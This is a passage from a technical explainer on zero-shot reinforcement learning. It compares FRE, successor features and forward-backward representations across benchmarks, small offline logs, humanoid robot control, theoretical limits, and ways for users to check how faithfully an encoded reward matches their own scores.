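| Method | How a reward becomes z | Fixed before the user chooses |
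|---|---|---|
| FRE | A network reads scored states | The family of invented rewards |
| Successor features | Regression on the features | The features |
| FB | Average of score times B | The number of dimensions, and what B can observe |

Nobody has to supply rewards or features for FB, but Touati and colleagues point out that it still restricts the choice of reward, so it differs less from the other methods than it seems to. With d dimensions, FB's policies are exactly optimal only for rewards that are weighted sums of the d outputs of B. A designer can also restrict B deliberately, for example by giving it only the robot's position as input. The dimensions are then used for rewards based on position, but the user can no longer reward anything else.

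None of the three really trains without rewards, either. Successor features and FB draw random values of z during training, each of which stands for some reward. Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues call such training "pseudo reward-free" in *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025). They trace errors to a limited search among policies, a poor encoding of the reward, and imperfect learning. In a small grid world where they could calculate every error exactly, the methods had similar total errors from different sources.

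### Early results

Touati and colleagues compared FB with ten sets of successor features on 13 tasks, using logs from three exploration methods. They specified most tasks by providing 10,000 states labeled with rewards. Averaged over tasks and logs, FB reached 81% of the performance of TD3, an ordinary value-based method trained on the same log with the task's rewards. The best successor features reached 74%, and most of the others performed inconsistently. These percentages don't measure the quality of the logs, because a poor log also lowers TD3's score. All the environments were deterministic.

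Frans and colleagues compared the three methods with far fewer scored states for FRE, 32 against 5,120 for the others. Scores run from 0 to 100:

| Tasks | FRE | FB | Successor features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot in a maze, all tasks | 53 | 26 | 12 |
| Walker and two-legged runner, reaching a goal | 76 | 30 | 50 |
| Walker and two-legged runner, moving at a given speed | 27 | 58 | 32 |
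| Robot arm in a kitchen | 66 | 3 | 1 |

FRE was better overall than FB but clearly worse at controlling speed. On goal-reaching tasks, a value-based method that used only hindsight relabeling with goals did about as well as FRE on the walker and in the kitchen, and much better on the runner, scoring 100 against FRE's 58. But that method can't be given a reward for speed or direction.

Training on all three families of invented rewards gave FRE a higher total score than training on any one or two of them. The team also tried adding rewards that depend only on position or velocity, an option for designers who know roughly what users will want. The team calls its choice of families somewhat ad hoc and doesn't know whether a generally best choice exists.

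### Small and narrow logs

All the logs in Touati and colleagues' tests, and some in Frans and colleagues', came from programs built to explore, whereas most existing recordings come from machines doing a job. Jeen, Bewley and Cullen (2023), in *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning from Low Quality Data*, found that FB overestimates the value of unrecorded actions, as ordinary value-based methods do, and that the overestimates grow as the log gets smaller or less varied. In one test, they removed every leftward action from a maze log, and FB failed to reach either of two goals even though the remaining steps were enough to reach both.

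Their remedy is the pessimism of ordinary offline learning, applied to many randomly drawn values of z instead of one reward. One version lowers the estimated values of unrecorded actions, and the other lowers the estimated chance that such actions lead anywhere. The first version reached both goals in the maze. The table gives typical scores across 17 tasks:

| Log | FB | Lower values | Lower chances |
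|---|---|---|---|
| Full log, exploration that seeks novelty | 389 | 390 | 396 |
| Full log, exploration that seeks varied skills | 269 | 280 | 283 |
| Full log, random actions | 111 | 131 | 133 |
| 100,000 steps from each log | 99 | 148 | 136 |

Pessimism helped a lot on the small logs and did not hurt performance on the large ones. On the small logs, the pessimistic versions beat CQL, although CQL had trained on the task's own rewards. But the choice of log made more difference than the choice of method, and nearly every method failed on 100,000 random steps.

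On D4RL's locomotion logs, which come from policies trained for a single task, plain FB reached only 10% of CQL's score, and adding pessimism raised this to about two thirds at best. Choosing a reward after training may therefore be hardest with single-task logs, the kind that companies are most likely to own.

### Humanoids that take a reward as input

Recent results with humanoids don't rely on a fixed log alone. In *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025) used FB to train a simulated humanoid through 30 million steps of its own practice. A second network rewarded it for moving like the people in 29 hours of motion-capture recordings.

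The team then gave it 45 reward functions, for behaviors such as jumping and moving forward. For each one, the software spent about 7 seconds relabeling stored states with the new reward and 3 seconds computing z. The policy earned 61% as much reward as TD3 trained from scratch on each task, and a larger version earned 72%. Human judges thought the zero-shot policy and TD3 succeeded about equally often, but found the zero-shot policy's movements more natural on 83% of the tasks. The policy had learned this more natural style from the recordings, because the reward functions didn't specify it. But the humanoid struggled with tasks unlike the recorded motions, such as moving on the ground.

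Tirinzoni and colleagues tested whether the practice was necessary by training a version of FB on a fixed log of all 30 million steps. This version did substantially worse than the successful policy, even though the log contained all the data that policy had collected.

*BFM-Zero* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to a real humanoid robot, the Unitree G1, after training in simulation. Users can give the robot a reward, a pose or a motion to follow. Adding a reward for raising the arms to one for walking backward makes the robot do both. The computed z depends on which stored states the software happens to sample, so the same reward can produce different ways of raising an arm. Results were consistent for one walking reward, but for another, a few samples led to very poor behavior.

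The encoder doesn't always find the best input z. With a 4 kg weight attached, the robot lost its balance on one leg within 5 seconds when it used the encoder's z. A search over values of z found one that kept it balanced for more than 15 seconds, without any change to the networks.

Users of this robot can choose only part of the reward. During training, the team added fixed penalties for behavior such as pushing a joint to its limit, and these shaped the policy for every z. This is sensible, since users will rarely include joint limits in their rewards.

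### Whether one representation can serve every reward

*Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026) still describes successor features and FB as the best zero-shot methods. Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) are more skeptical about FB. In *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, they prove that an exact representation needs at least as many dimensions as there are state-action pairs. Ten rooms and four actions require 40, and continuous positions require infinitely many. With fewer dimensions, the value estimates for some rewards are always arbitrarily wrong, and a bigger network doesn't help. This result concerns the worst rewards, but the circular track shows that a few dimensions can be enough for the rewards people care about.

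Their other concern is that FB's training may never converge, because the policy depends on F and F depends on the policy. In an environment with three states and three actions, FB still had noticeable errors after 100,000 updates. Their alternative, one-step FB, learns only which states the behavior policy goes on to visit, then improves on that policy once for each reward. In the same environment, its errors fell below one millionth, though they were measured against its own, easier target.

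The first three rows give total reward, and the last three give success rates in percent:

| Environment | FB | One-step FB | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 400 | 379 | 619 |
| Two-legged runner | 271 | 378 | 187 |
| Four-legged robot | 246 | 645 | 546 |
| Four-legged robot in a large maze | 25 | 30 | 34 |
| The same robot in a maze with teleporters | 16 | 11 | 29 |
| Robot arm moving a cube | 2 | 3 | 30 |

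One-step FB is simpler than FB and usually better, but no method does well everywhere. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that a single improvement may not be enough when the best behavior is far from the recorded behavior. The low scores in the lower half also show that generality still reduces performance. In the teleporter maze, BGP, which handles only goals, reached 90% in a separate study.

### Checking a reward before using it

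Like other value-based methods, all three need a reward that depends only on the current state or step, so a user still can't ask for a return of exactly −9.

Within that limit, the user can choose any reward, but the policy receives only the part that the encoder keeps. Suppose the designer of the household robot had left bumps out of the features. The user scores the first drive with −1, −6, −1 and −1. Moves are the only feature left, so the regression gives every move a reward of −2.25. Left and right are then equally good in the corridor, and the robot may hit the chair however large the user makes the penalty for bumps.

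A user can catch this mistake by comparing the encoded reward with their own scores. Here the encoded reward for the collision is −2.25, but the user scored it −6. With FRE, the user can also compare the decoder's predictions with their scores for states that the encoder hasn't seen. If the difference is large, the designer has to add a feature or a family of rewards and train again.

The check covers only the reward. After the user scores a few attic states, the reward "be in the attic" may pass perfectly even if the log contains too few trips up the stairs for the policy to have learned how to get there.
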